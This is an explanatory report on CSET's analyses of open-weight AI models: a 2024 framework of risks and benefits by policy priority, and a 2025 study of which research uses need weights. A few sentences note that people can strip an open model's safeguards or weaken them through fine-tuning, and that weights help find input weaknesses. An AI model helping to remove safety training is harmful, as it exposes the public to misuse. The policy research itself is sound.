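# CSET's research on open foundation models and their risks and benefits

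## What is an open model, and what benefits and risks did CSET see in 2024?

An open foundation model is a large artificial intelligence (AI) model whose developer lets anyone download its weights, the learned numbers that make it work. Well-known examples include Meta's Llama models and those of the French company Mistral AI. Developers who publish a model's weights give up control over who uses it and for what, and since 2023 the US government has been weighing whether to restrict the practice. Researchers at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) have written two studies relevant to that decision. Georgetown University established CSET in its Walsh School of Foreign Service in January 2019 to study the security effects of new technologies and give policymakers nonpartisan analysis.

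On March 12, 2024, CSET published *Open Foundation Models*, a blog post by Kyle Miller, whom CSET lists as a senior research analyst on its CyberAI Project. The post describes the benefits and risks of open models and presents no new data. A longer issue brief, *The Use of Open Models in Research* (Miller, Hoffmann and Gelles, 2025), examines how scientists use open models in published papers.

### Weights, access and degrees of openness

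A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many tasks. Training sets the model's weights, the numbers it uses to turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Only a few companies can afford to train a large model from scratch. Anyone who obtains the weights avoids that expense but still needs the skill and computing power to run the model.

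Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually on a small dataset, to adapt it to a task or field. For example, a hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiology reports. Unlike fine-tuning, prompting does not change the model. It means giving a model inputs and studying its outputs, which requires no access to the weights.

CSET calls a model open if its weights are available online and closed if the developer keeps them private. Some closed models are used only within the company that built them. Others can have millions of users, who reach them through a website, as with ChatGPT, or through an application programming interface (API), which lets a user's program send requests to a model the developer hosts. The developer decides what the API allows. Some developers offer fine-tuning through an API, but the user never holds the resulting weights, and the developer can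 watch for abuse and cut off access.

"Open-source" is a narrower term. Software is open-source if its licence meets ten criteria. Miller points out that Meta's licence for Llama 2 does not meet them all, so the model is open but not open-source. The Open Source Initiative (OSI) has a separate definition for AI, which requires developers to release the weights, the complete code for training and running the model, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Everyone must also be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. Many open models do not meet the requirements for training data and training code.

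Openness is therefore a matter of degree, and how much a person needs depends on what they want to do. Running or adapting a model takes the weights and a little code. Seeing the training data helps to explain why a model gives a certain answer. Rebuilding the model takes nearly everything, including the training code and the checkpoints, which are copies the developer saved partway through training. Without these, OSI argues, auditors struggle to tell when and where a bias entered the model. CSET still counts a model as open if its weights are available, because access to weights allowed a community of outside users and developers to form and is the subject of the debate.

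### The occasion and the question

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It gave the Secretary of Commerce 270 days to consult the public and report to the president on "dual-use foundation models" with widely available weights. The order defines a dual-use foundation model as one that has at least tens of billions of parameters and performs well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. The order's first example is a model that helps non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

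The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency in charge, published its questions in the Federal Register (2024) on February 26 and took comments until March 27. Miller's post came out halfway through that period. NTIA delivered its report before President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). The report found too little evidence of added risk to justify restrictions at that time.

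Miller asked what might happen, given the AI capabilities of early 2024, if the US government left open models unregulated, meaning it set no rules on the release of weights. His question covered more models than the order did. Llama 2, for example, came in sizes from 7 to 70 billion parameters, and the smallest version fell below the order's threshold.

Miller also narrowed the question by deliberately leaving out future capabilities. He reasoned that claims about benefits or extreme risks become more speculative the further ahead one looks. This keeps the post close to what people could observe in 2024, but it also removes much of the opposing case. Miller opens with quotations from both camps, including an objection from the Centre for the Governance of AI to publishing highly capable models that it expected in the near future. As Miller says, a person can favour opening today's models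 and oppose opening future ones, and an analysis of today's models is of little use to that person. His list of malicious uses reflects the same choice. It covers disinformation, scams, non-consensual deepfake imagery and support for cyberattacks through phishing and reconnaissance, but not biological weapons.

### Five priorities

Miller sorted the arguments about open models by what a person cares about most, because he thought dividing the debate into supporters and opponents oversimplified it. He made a table for each of five priorities, in which a benefit is anything that serves the priority and a risk is anything that threatens it. Each table also has a row for effects he called ambiguous, because nobody knew how large they were or whether they would help or harm the priority.

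People who put research and innovation first want better AI and more people working on it, so for them the main benefit of open models is a lower cost of entry. A university group or small firm that could never train a large model can take one that Meta has trained, fine-tune it on its own data and hardware, and share the result on Hugging Face, a website where developers exchange models. The main risk is that if customers switch to free models, the companies that sell access to closed ones will earn less and may invest less in expensive research. CSET could not say how many newcomers can use open models this way, since many lack the data for fine-tuning or the computing power for large-scale experiments. It was also unclear whether releasing weights without documentation helps research as much as releasing both.

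On national security and international competition, the aim is to advance AI at home and slow it among adversaries. Much of the open-source software community and many organisations that do open AI research are in the United States and allied countries. CSET thought this might let the United States benefit more from open models than its adversaries do, and give it more influence over international norms. The most serious risk is that open models could undermine export controls. The United States limits China's access to computing power to slow the training of advanced models, but an open model is already trained, and fine-tuning it takes far less computing power than training it did. By 2024 capable open models were also coming from DeepSeek in China and TII in the United Arab Emirates, and CSET left open how much such developers had relied on American releases. This matters for policy because,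 if they had relied on them little, an American restriction would hinder American researchers more than foreign ones.

People who care most about visibility and oversight want to know who is building AI, how they test it and where it spreads. Developers of open models often disclose more than developers of closed ones. Platforms such as Hugging Face let outsiders follow many models and their fine-tuned descendants, and a regulator could start with the handful of companies that make many of the popular base models. The risk is that the original developer cannot see what others do with the model after release. Someone who fine-tunes a private copy need not tell anybody, so the platforms reveal almost nothing about people who want to hide their work. CSET classed secrecy about training data as an ambiguous effect. If a developer does not disclose what went into a base model, nobody can fully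 scrutinise the models that descend from it, but it was unclear how much this hampers oversight as a whole.

The safety and security argument for openness is that outsiders can find vulnerabilities and biases that a model's developer misses, as they do with flaws in open-source software. But outsiders can also remove an open model's safety features, and the developer has little to deter them except licence terms, which a fraudster will ignore. Users can remove safeguards from some closed models too, through a fine-tuning API, but the developer keeps control of the altered model. Fine-tuning may even weaken safeguards by accident. CSET did not know whether openness helps attackers or defenders more. The comparison with open-source software is weakest when it comes to repairs, because a flaw in a model can be harder to patch than a flaw in ordinary code, and people who have fine-tuned an older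 version may not be able to adopt the fix.

The remaining priority is a balanced distribution of power in industry, which concerns who can take part in AI development and whether a few firms gain excessive economic or political influence from it. Open weights let people use and build on a model without asking the company that made it. But only rich companies can train a large model and then give it away. Smaller organisations that build on these models come to depend on those companies, which keep much of the know-how. CSET considered it uncertain whether open models would catch up with the most advanced closed ones. They might if making models ever larger began to bring diminishing returns, or if a leading company published its best work.

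### One release, seen from each priority

Suppose a company publishes a capable language model and learns a month later that, after a little fine-tuning, it writes convincing fraudulent letters in dozens of languages. The company deletes the files from its website, but thousands of people already have copies, and the company cannot recall them or control how people use them.

Publishing a model's weights helps researchers because anyone with a copy can repeat an experiment years later. Developers of closed models retire old versions, which makes findings about those versions impossible to replicate, as Miller and colleagues later observed. National security officials have to consider that engineers in a rival state also keep their copies, whatever Washington later decides. Officials responsible for oversight lose the usage records that an API would have produced and have to rely on what people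 post publicly. Independent testers can study a fault in the model and publish a fix, but nobody can force people who use the model for fraud to install it. A small firm that has built a product on the model is protected from a supplier raising prices or withdrawing the service, but it has no say in whether a better version will follow.

### How far the method goes

These people could agree on every fact about the release and still judge it differently because they want different things. Such differences explain much of the dispute over open models, but not all of it. Miller acknowledges that two people who both put safety first can still disagree about the facts, if one trusts outside testers to find the flaws and the other expects criminals to exploit them first.

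The tables do not provide a verdict either, because Miller doesn't estimate the probability or size of any effect or weigh one priority against another. He also warns readers not to count the entries, since they differ in kind. His safety table lists six risks and two benefits, and his research table lists two risks and four benefits. But several of the six safety risks follow from the developer's loss of control, so the counts depend heavily on how finely he divided the material.

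Closed models carry some of the same benefits and risks as open ones. Miller marks the entries where the overlap is significant, nine out of forty, but does not estimate how much benefit or risk is specific to open models. Other researchers use the term "marginal risk" for the risk that releasing a model adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. Two weeks before Miller's post, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani, Klyman, et al., 2024) offered a framework for assessing marginal risk. It attributed the disagreement over open models to imprecise claims about their effects on society, while Miller stressed priorities and uncertainty.

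In October 2023, MIT researchers studied what a malicious user could learn from an open model about making a pandemic pathogen, and they urged policymakers to prevent the spread of model weights. Stanford HAI, Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, described this case when it presented the marginal-risk paper. Judging the marginal risk would also require finding out how much the same user could learn from a web search. Miller's tables have no place for that comparison. He mentions research on marginal risk in one line and calls the overall implications unclear. The marginal-risk framework is the better tool for deciding whether a particular danger justifies a rule. The tables are useful earlier, when an official is still working out which claims need testing and who would gain or lose from a rule.

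### The recommendations

Miller mainly recommended that NTIA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, another Commerce Department agency, do research to reduce the ambiguity in all five priorities as far as possible. They could study how much open models help adversaries keep pace, whether open-model developers adopt safety measures, and how far established companies can use the open ecosystem for their own benefit.

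Miller also suggested light transparency duties. An organisation that opens a foundation model might have to disclose, in general terms, the model's design, the resources used to train it and its intended use. This would be a small burden and would probably help. But it would bind only the original developers, who are already the most visible. Miller himself says visibility is worst among those who use and alter a model in private, and a disclosure by Meta would not cover what they do.

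Miller advised policymakers to reassess the balance of risks and benefits as specific new capabilities appear, but not to give too much weight to hypothetical risks from capabilities that do not yet exist. Rules based on such fears could stifle innovation, concentrate power in a few companies or push developers abroad. Miller also advised against assuming that open models will always lag far behind closed ones, because training is becoming more efficient and a company may decide to publish a frontier model. These two pieces of advice are hard to reconcile, because if a government waits until a dangerous capability appears in an open model, it will be too late to take that model back. Governments could instead watch frontier closed models and decide on a rule before open models match them. Miller did not go as far as suggesting this, but NTIA had asked commenters for a related estimate of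 the time between a closed model's release and that of an open model with similar performance.

The case for openness relies most heavily on the belief that open models are good for science, and CSET included this belief among the research topics it proposed to the agencies. Miller wanted to know how large the benefit is and what kinds of research open models have made possible that closed models have not.

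## How do researchers use open models in ways that closed models do not allow?

In an October 2025 issue brief, Miller and two CSET colleagues, Mia Hoffmann and Rebecca Gelles, studied what research open models make possible. They reviewed several hundred papers, recorded what the researchers had done with the models, and asked whether the same work would have been possible without the weights. They did not try to measure how much science gains from open models.

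CSET counted "use cases", meaning ways of observing, changing or interacting with a model, whatever the purpose of the research. A team trying to make a model less toxic and a team trying to make it faster may both study its internal layers, and the brief records the same use case for both.

### How the authors chose and read the papers

The study began with eight families of open language models, a family being the models that a developer releases under one name, often in several sizes. The eight were GPT-2 from OpenAI, Llama 2 and Llama 3 from Meta, Mistral from Mistral AI, Falcon from TII, Phi-3 from Microsoft, and Qwen and Qwen1.5 from Alibaba. To qualify, a family needed a model among the 100 most downloaded on Hugging Face and at least four appearances on that site's Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked open models by test scores. It also had to date from April 2024 or earlier, so that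 other researchers had time to publish work using it. Each Alibaba family missed one of these criteria, but the study included both to cover more Chinese models.

They then searched CSET's collection of more than 260 million scholarly articles for papers that named a model family in the title or abstract. For each family, they took up to 100 of the most cited papers, excluding any with fewer than two citations. This produced 557 papers: 100 for each of five families, 35 for Qwen, and 11 each for Qwen1.5 and Phi-3.

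Many of these papers only mentioned a model, and others involved only prompting one, which is also possible with a closed model. CSET removed both groups and examined the text of the rest. It recorded a use case only if a quotation from the paper supported it, and a second or third reader reviewed difficult papers. This left 258 papers that needed access to weights, or 242 after removing duplicates. Of the 100 Mistral papers, 66 qualified, compared with only 12 of the 100 Falcon papers.

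For comparison, CSET reviewed 195 papers that named GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude 3, both closed models. In 129 of them, researchers used the models, always by prompting. OpenAI also sold fine-tuning, so CSET searched separately for papers that used it and found eight that fine-tuned GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, bringing the closed-model sample to 137. Because those eight came from a separate search, they can't be used to estimate how common such fine-tuning is.

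The table lists the seven use cases found in the open sample. The shares add up to more than 100% because many papers combine several uses. Each share is a percentage of the papers that needed weights, so the table does not show how often researchers use an open model for prompting alone.

| Use case | What researchers do | Share of the 258 papers | Possible through a closed model's API? |
|---|---|---|---|
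| Fine-tuning | Train the model further for a task or field | 67% | Partly |
| Examination | Study its weights and internal processes | 27% | Partly |
| Compression | Reduce the memory and computing power it needs | 27% | No |
| Modification | Alter it in some other way | 16% | No |
| Continued pretraining | Broaden its knowledge with large amounts of text | 8% | No |
| Combination | Join models or parts of models | 8% | No |
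| Hardware benchmarking | Measure how it runs on particular devices | 1% (three papers) | No |

### Training a model further

In training, a program shows the model an example, measures how far the model's output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Fine-tuning continues this process with new examples. Researchers fine-tuned an open model in 174 papers, and in 149 of those they gave it new data, often to fill a gap in its knowledge.

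*LlaSMol* (Yu, Baker and colleagues, 2024) addressed one such gap, in chemistry. The team, at Ohio State University, assembled 3.3 million pairs of questions and answers covering 14 tasks, such as predicting the product of a reaction or the toxicity of a compound, and used them to fine-tune four open models of about 7 billion parameters each. The best one outperformed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus by a wide margin, though it did not match the leading models built for a single chemistry task. GPT-4 and Claude had not trained on the new data, so the result shows the value of the data and of fine-tuning rather than a general advantage of open models over closed ones. Having several open models also let the team test how much the choice of starting model matters. The version based on Mistral, a general-purpose model, did better than the one based on Galactica, a model trained for scientific work.

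Other researchers invent new methods of fine-tuning. Ordinary fine-tuning may change every weight, so a user has to store a full copy of the model for each task. In *Prefix-Tuning*, Li and Liang (2021) left GPT-2's weights unchanged and placed a short sequence of trainable vectors (lists of numbers), called a prefix, before the input. GPT-2 processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its internal state at each token depends on that token and the states before it. Li and Liang set the internal states at the prefix positions directly, in every layer, instead of computing them from tokens. They used training to find the values that made the correct output most probable. The prefix influences everything after it, as a written instruction would, but it does not have to correspond to real words.

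A prefix has about 0.1% as many parameters as the model. With a prefix, GPT-2 turned tables of data into sentences about as well as a fully fine-tuned copy, and better when there were few training examples. Li and Liang also tested the method on another open model, BART, where it was somewhat worse than full fine-tuning at summarising news articles. Nobody could develop this method through an API that accepts only text, because it involves changing the model's internal states and calculating how each change affects the output. By the time of CSET's brief, other publications had cited Li and Liang's paper more than 4,000 times.

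Continued pretraining usually continues the model's original training task, predicting the next token in ordinary text, and updates most or all of the weights. Zeming Chen and colleagues, for example, produced the Meditron medical models by training Llama 2 on a large collection of medical articles, abstracts and guidelines. Continued pretraining takes far more data and computing power than most fine-tuning, which may be why few papers do it. No fixed amount of data separates continued pretraining from fine-tuning, and Miller and colleagues mostly used each paper's own term, so the split between 67% and 8% partly reflects how papers described their work.

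### Looking inside a model

Researchers examine a model's internals to learn how it produces its answers. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 predicts the next word. The model represents each token as a vector, and each layer modifies that vector in turn. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Geva and colleagues applied the same conversion between layers to follow the prediction as it developed.

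They concentrated on the feed-forward part of each layer, which adds an update to the vector. The update is a sum, m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, in which the vectors v are fixed weights of the model and the multipliers m depend on the input. Because the update is a sum, the team could convert each v into vocabulary separately and see which tokens it made more likely. One v promoted "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda", along with "burgers" and "sushi".

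To check whether vectors in GPT-2 correspond to recognizable concepts, graduate students inspected the thirty top-ranked tokens for each of 120 vectors and assigned 37% of the tokens to a concept. The figure was 16% for random vectors, so people do find patterns in noise, but less than half as often. The team got stronger evidence by increasing the weight of ten vectors, which cut the toxicity of GPT-2's text by almost half. This method requires researchers to read the model's weights and change their effect while the model runs.

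Researchers also examine open models to study their security. With access to the weights, they can calculate which changes to an input would affect the output most, and can find weaknesses more efficiently than by trial and error.

### Making models smaller and faster

Researchers can compress a model by storing each weight less precisely (quantization), removing weights (pruning), or training a smaller "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher" (distillation). *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice* (Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024) describes how a team at the chip company NVIDIA combined pruning with distillation to reduce a Mistral model from 12 billion parameters to 8 billion.

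The team did not have the model's original training data, so they first trained the model on about 100 billion tokens of their own data, which made it a better teacher for that data. Next they ran 1,024 samples through the model and ranked its internal components by how strongly they responded. They cut the lowest-ranked components, which made the layers narrower without changing the number of layers. Pruning damages a model, so they retrained the smaller version, the student, on 380 billion tokens, using the original model as the teacher. At each token, the teacher gives every possible next token a probability p, and the student gives it a probability q. Training reduced the gap between these probabilities, which the team measured as the sum of p log(p/q) over all possible next tokens.

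The compressed model beat Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on all nine tests that the team reported for models without instruction training. Meta trained its model on 15 trillion tokens, about forty times as many as NVIDIA used for retraining. That comparison makes the method look more efficient than it is, because it leaves out the original training of the 12-billion-parameter model. The older Mistral 7B scored slightly higher than the compressed model on one test, 83.2 to 83.0, although CSET repeats the team's statement that the compressed model outperformed all others of similar size "across the board".

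This form of distillation requires the teacher's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. A cruder form trains the student only on text the teacher generates. That works with a closed model, and CSET counts it as prompting. NVIDIA published its compressed models, and other researchers have since tested them. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports on a version of Llama 3.1 from which NVIDIA had removed half the layers. Even after further fine-tuning, the pruned model retained only about half of the original accuracy on school mathematics problems.

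CSET uses "modification" for changes that fit none of its other categories. The most influential example in this category concerns attention, the step in which a language model scores how relevant the tokens in a text are to one another. A text of N tokens produces N × N scores, so doubling its length quadruples the number of scores. Standard software writes the whole table of scores to the graphics processor's main memory and reads it back, which can take longer than the arithmetic. *FlashAttention* (Dao, Fu et al., 2022) avoids this by processing the table in blocks small enough to fit in the processor's much faster on-chip memory.

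Attention turns each row of scores into proportions that add up to one by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials across the row. The difficulty is that this sum seems to require the whole row at once. Dao and colleagues kept a running maximum m and a running sum of the exponentials of each score minus m. If a new block contains a higher score, m′, the program multiplies the old sum by e^(m−m′) and continues. The result is exactly what the standard method gives, but memory use grows in proportion to N instead of N².

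In a test on GPT-2, the new algorithm did 13% more arithmetic but moved 4.4 gigabytes of data through main memory instead of 40.3, and it finished in 7.3 milliseconds instead of 41.7. It made training GPT-2 up to three times faster. At least seven other papers in CSET's sample used the algorithm. A later survey, *Not All Attention Is Equal* (2026), reports a typical gain of two to three times over standard software. The GPT-2 study may not belong in a count of research that needed published weights, because training speed depends on a model's design and code, and little on the particular weights OpenAI produced.

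Researchers can also modify open models to change how they behave. Wei Zhao and colleagues identified layers critical to safety in Llama 2 and Mistral and edited them, which made the models better at resisting attempts to bypass their safeguards.

### Combining models and testing hardware

The simplest way to merge two models of the same design is to average their corresponding weights. Yanis Labrak and colleagues tried three ways of merging a general-purpose model with one specialised in biology. The merged models, which were also fine-tuned, performed about as well on medical tests as GPT-3.5 Turbo, a leading closed model at the time. Researchers can also connect models that handle different kinds of data. Omar Alfarghaly and colleagues at Cairo University joined an image-recognition model trained on chest X-rays to a language model so that the combined system could draft radiology reports.

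Researchers need a model's weights to benchmark it on particular hardware, because no closed model's API lets the user choose the machine it runs on. Yuan Yao and colleagues compressed a version of Llama 3 that handles both images and text, and showed that it could run on a MacBook Pro and a Xiaomi phone.

### What a closed model's API allows

CSET distinguishes eight use cases, the seven in the table plus prompting. To judge whether a study could have used a closed model, CSET compared the study with what OpenAI's fine-tuning API offered, because that service was relatively customisable.

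In June 2025, users of this API could choose among eight closed models and upload up to 512 MB of training data. Microsoft, which also offers fine-tuning of OpenAI's models, has the same limit for each file. OpenAI offered three training methods, which its guide *Fine-Tuning Techniques* (2025) compares. Supervised fine-tuning uses examples of good answers, direct preference optimization uses pairs of better and worse answers, and reinforcement fine-tuning uses scores for the model's own answers. Users could set the number of examples per adjustment, the relative size of the adjustments and the number of passes through the data. During training, they saw the error on the training data, the error on data held back for checking, and the share of training tokens that the model predicted correctly.

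These limits ruled out most of the fine-tuning and examination in the open sample. Li and Liang could not have added a prefix, because the API did not offer that method, and Geva and colleagues could not have seen the vectors they studied. The data limit is a weaker obstacle, because users could ask OpenAI to raise it. The Ohio State chemistry data would have exceeded or come close to the 512 MB limit, because fitting in 3.3 million examples would leave about 155 characters for each question, its answer and the formatting. Some papers did not state how much data they used, so Miller and colleagues could not tell whether the API would have been enough for that work.

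The line between open and closed use cases also depends on business decisions. Developers could give researchers much deeper access through an API, but they have reasons not to, including revenue and protecting trade secrets. While CSET was working on the brief, OpenAI halved its 1 GB data limit and added two of the three training methods. CSET still counted direct preference optimization as an open-model use because OpenAI did not yet offer it when the researchers in the sample did their work.

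OpenAI has since begun to close its self-serve fine-tuning service. It stopped accepting new customers on May 7, 2026, and existing customers will not be able to start new training jobs from January 6, 2027. Models they have already fine-tuned will keep running until OpenAI retires the underlying model. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-3.5 Turbo, including fine-tuned versions. As a result, other researchers can no longer expect to repeat many of the closed-model studies in CSET's comparison on the same model through the standard API.

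### Why some researchers prefer closed models

Researchers who only need to prompt a model often have good reasons to choose a closed one. The most capable models have tended to be closed since GPT-2, so anyone studying how frontier models behave needs access to them. An API or website is also easier to use than a downloaded model and does not require researchers to have their own computing equipment, which matters especially to those outside computer science.

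Researchers can do substantial work with prompting alone. Jiawei Liu and colleagues prompted 26 open and closed models to write code and tested whether it worked. Ganqu Cui and colleagues had GPT-4 rate and comment on other models' answers, and collected more than a million pieces of feedback for use in training.

Limited fine-tuning is also enough to study a model's outputs. Lukas Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 and the open Llama 1 on invented facts of the form "A is B" and found that neither model could then infer that "B is A". They needed only 3,600 examples and no access to the model's internals. Xiangyu Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's API to show that fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo could weaken its safety training, even when the new data was harmless. They needed a capable model with safeguards already in place, which the API provided.

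The restrictions still left gaps in some of these studies. Michael Bommarito and Daniel Martin Katz, who fine-tuned GPT-3.5 for the American bar exam, could change a few settings but could do little to interpret their effects. Jiageng Mao and colleagues trained the same model to plan the movements of a self-driving car. They could not measure how long the model itself took to respond, so they did not know whether it would be fast enough for real traffic.

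### Who wrote the papers

Universities and other educational organisations contributed authors to 87% of the papers in the open sample, companies contributed authors to 50%, and about 35% were collaborations between the two. The large academic share fits the argument that open models lower the cost of entry, but Miller and colleagues think universities dominate the sample mainly because academics are more likely to publish. Users of open models also vary in how much computing power they have. Li and Liang ran their table experiments on ordinary graphics cards, whereas the NVIDIA team used 32 of the company's H100 servers.

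About 65% of the papers had authors at American organisations and 38% had authors at Chinese ones. Britain and Canada followed with 6% each. The American and Chinese figures overlap because 12% of the papers had authors in both countries. Only 37% were purely American and 18% purely Chinese. CSET notes that the two countries also lead AI research as a whole, so these shares do not show that either uses open models unusually heavily.

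## How far does the evidence on research use reach?

Miller and colleagues wanted to know which uses of a language model require its weights, and their method suits that question. A single paper in which scientists removed parts of a model is enough to show that they do this with open weights and could not do it through an API. An unrepresentative sample may miss some uses, but reviewers who read the papers correctly will not record false ones. To catch misreadings, CSET rechecked a random selection of papers at the end. It considers its labels highly accurate but accepts that it may have overlooked some uses.

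The brief cannot show how often scientists choose open models or how much research would be lost without them, which policymakers would also like to know. CSET reviewed at most 100 papers per model family, although the search had found 1,163 eligible papers for GPT-2 and 197 for Mistral, so the sample does not reflect how popular each family is.

Published papers don't show how much research would have been lost without open models, because they report only what researchers did with them. Some researchers would have had no substitute. Others might have trained a small model themselves, worked with a company that owned one, or changed their question to one they could answer by prompting a model.

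### What the 67% figure describes

CSET calculated this figure after removing papers that only prompted a model, so it does not show that two-thirds of the scientists who use open models fine-tune them. Suppose 100 papers use an open model, 50 of them only prompt it, and 33 fine-tune it. CSET's method would give fine-tuning a share of 33 out of 50, or 66%, although only 33% of the 100 papers fine-tuned the model.

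Nobody can work out the true share from the published totals. The 299 papers that CSET set aside include some that prompted a model and some that only mentioned one, and the brief does not say how many there were of each. The share of fine-tuning among users in the sample could be anywhere from 31% (174 of 557 papers), if all 299 used the model, to 67%, if none did.

Dropping the prompting papers from the review of open models also affects the comparison with closed models, because CSET kept such papers when it reviewed GPT-4 and Claude 3. The two samples show that open models allow more kinds of use, but not that people who choose open models do less prompting.

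### Papers and models outside the sample

Miller and colleagues concede that their search missed papers that use a model without naming it in the title or abstract, but they see no reason to think those papers use open models in systematically different ways.

The papers CSET missed probably contain more prompting and routine fine-tuning, and less compression and examination, than the ones it read. A team that invents a way to compress Llama 2 will probably name the model in the abstract, because the paper is about the model. A hospital team that uses Llama 2 to sort patient records is more likely to put the medical result in the abstract and name the model in the methods section. Including the missed papers would change the percentages but not the list of uses.

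Ranking papers by citations probably pushes the sample in the same direction, since researchers more often cite a reusable method than a narrow application. CSET acknowledges that citations are an imperfect sign of impact, that freely available papers attract more of them, and that authors sometimes cite themselves. It argues that no equally valid measure would have worked for so many papers, which is reasonable but does not remove the bias.

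The choice of models also dates the results, which the authors call "largely historical". Only 17 of the 258 entries concern Alibaba's Qwen families. CSET's download counts came from Hugging Face, while many Chinese users download from a rival site, ModelScope. The April 2024 cutoff excluded DeepSeek's R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3, which the brief cites as reasons to keep measuring. Researchers can't simply repeat the study with newer models, because Hugging Face has closed the leaderboard CSET used.

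None of the eight families came with open training data, so the brief cannot show what such data adds. CSET also has no evidence on companies and government agencies that use open models without publishing. That second gap could be large, because an organisation with confidential records has a strong reason to fine-tune a model on its own computers.

### How often scientists choose open models

*Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, August 2026), a much larger study, measured how often scientists choose open models. Dunivin searched the full text of 21 million scientific articles, whereas CSET relied on titles and abstracts. The search covered 159 model names, many of which have other meanings. In most papers, for example, "solar" refers to solar energy, not the language model SOLAR. Dunivin therefore trained small language models to classify whether a name referred to the model and whether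 the researchers had used it or only mentioned it. Another classifier removed statements disclosing the use of AI for tasks such as preparing the manuscript. This left 157,446 papers published between January 2023 and June 2026.

The classifier that separates use from mention agreed with its reference labels 89% of the time. A larger language model wrote those labels after Dunivin checked it against 150 hand-coded passages. That is probably good enough for identifying broad trends in a sample of this size.

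About 40% of the papers used a single model family. Dunivin concentrates on these because they show which model researchers pick when they need only one. Papers that compare several families usually include an open one, as 87% did in 2026. That year, 44% of single-family papers used an open model. The share using OpenAI's GPT models, which are mostly closed, fell from 81% in 2023 to 44% in 2026. Dunivin measured the growth of open models using the 48,129 papers with known author locations, where their share rose from 13% to 36%. The 2026 figure is lower in this group because papers that used open models were more often missing author locations.

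These figures fill a gap in CSET's work by measuring how common open models are, but they do not show how many papers needed weights. Dunivin counts any use of a model, including prompting, so a scientist who sends questions to Qwen through a website counts the same as one who retrains it. CSET identified the uses that need weights but did not measure what share of all research with language models depends on them.

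Dunivin's data also show how quickly CSET's selection of models became outdated. Two-thirds of CSET's 258 entries concern Llama or Mistral. Among single-family papers in 2026, Llama's share was 9%, down from 12% a year earlier, and Mistral's was below 1%. Qwen had 22%, which was half of the open-model choices, and Chinese models together made up about 60% of those choices. CSET's list of uses still applies, since people can prune or fine-tune Qwen as they did Llama.

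Much of the growth came from researchers in China. After adjusting for publication date and research field, Dunivin estimated how likely a single-family paper from 2026 was to use each type of model:

| Type of model | Paper with a Chinese institution | Paper with no observed link to China |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese open model | 37.1% | 9.2% |
| Other open model | 15.0% | 18.5% |

Dunivin concludes that openness itself does not explain the pattern, because if it did, researchers at Chinese institutions would also choose foreign open models more often. This does not quite follow, since a researcher who wants open weights and needs only one model may choose the one that works best in Chinese. The location data are also sparse where they matter most, as Dunivin could identify a country for only about 40% of the Qwen papers from 2026.

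Even so, Dunivin is right that scientists choose models for their price, their performance and the languages they support, as well as their openness. Some scientists who use open models could switch to closed ones without changing their experiments. The popularity of open models is therefore a poor measure of how much science depends on published weights.

### Is prompting a closed model good enough?

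CSET treats prompting as something open and closed models allow equally. In *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (March 2026) apply a stricter test, asking both whether a researcher can run an experiment and whether it supports a conclusion beyond that particular run. Their paper is an argument supported by examples and does not measure how researchers use models.

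One of their concerns is that a closed model can change while keeping its name. GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's performance on a test of recognising prime numbers differed by up to 60% between their March and June 2023 versions. Another is that people who use a closed product are using a whole system, which may add hidden instructions, filters, web search or a calculator to the model. If the system does well at arithmetic, an outsider cannot tell whether the model or the calculator is responsible.

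Closed systems also tend to return text without the probabilities the model assigned to possible next words. To test whether a model's predictions fit the physical world, researchers can give it a story about a camper who forgot her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead, then compare the probabilities of "leaves" and "water" as the next word. Leaves would work and water would not, but neither is a likely next word, so the model's text alone may not show whether "leaves" had the higher probability.

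Michaelov and colleagues accept the use of closed models to show that some system can do a task, and to produce answers that people can check, such as mathematical proofs. They think closed models could in principle also be adequate for measuring a model's performance or comparing it with others, but only if developers fixed these problems. Studying a model's internal mechanisms requires access to its weights, and sometimes to more than the weights.

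Some of the papers that CSET reviewed support this view. One team tested the mathematical ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4 through OpenAI's website because it did not yet have access to GPT-4 through an API. The team did not know exactly which version it was testing and could not set or see the temperature, which controls how random the answers are. Another team developed ways to get confidence estimates from closed models, and said that access to the models' internal scores would have eased some of the restrictions it faced. CSET rightly counts both papers as examples of research that closed models allow, but the researchers might have learned more with open models.

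CSET's classification therefore probably understates the scientific value of weights. It is based on whether a closed model permits a kind of experiment, and does not account for open models making the result easier to interpret or repeat. CSET also did not examine how researchers prompted open models, and Miller and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers may have changed settings that closed models do not expose.

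The argument concerns research about models and is weaker where a model is only a tool. For example, a historian who uses a model to transcribe old letters and checks every transcript by hand does not need to know why the model works. Researchers who study how AI products affect the public should generally test the products people use, as Michaelov and colleagues acknowledge.

Open weights do not guarantee sound conclusions either. A high score is weak evidence of ability if the test questions were in the training data, and outsiders can reliably check for this overlap only when the developer has published that data. The training data for Pythia, OLMo and SmolLM is public, but CSET studied none of these models.

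### Could developers offer deeper access and keep the weights?

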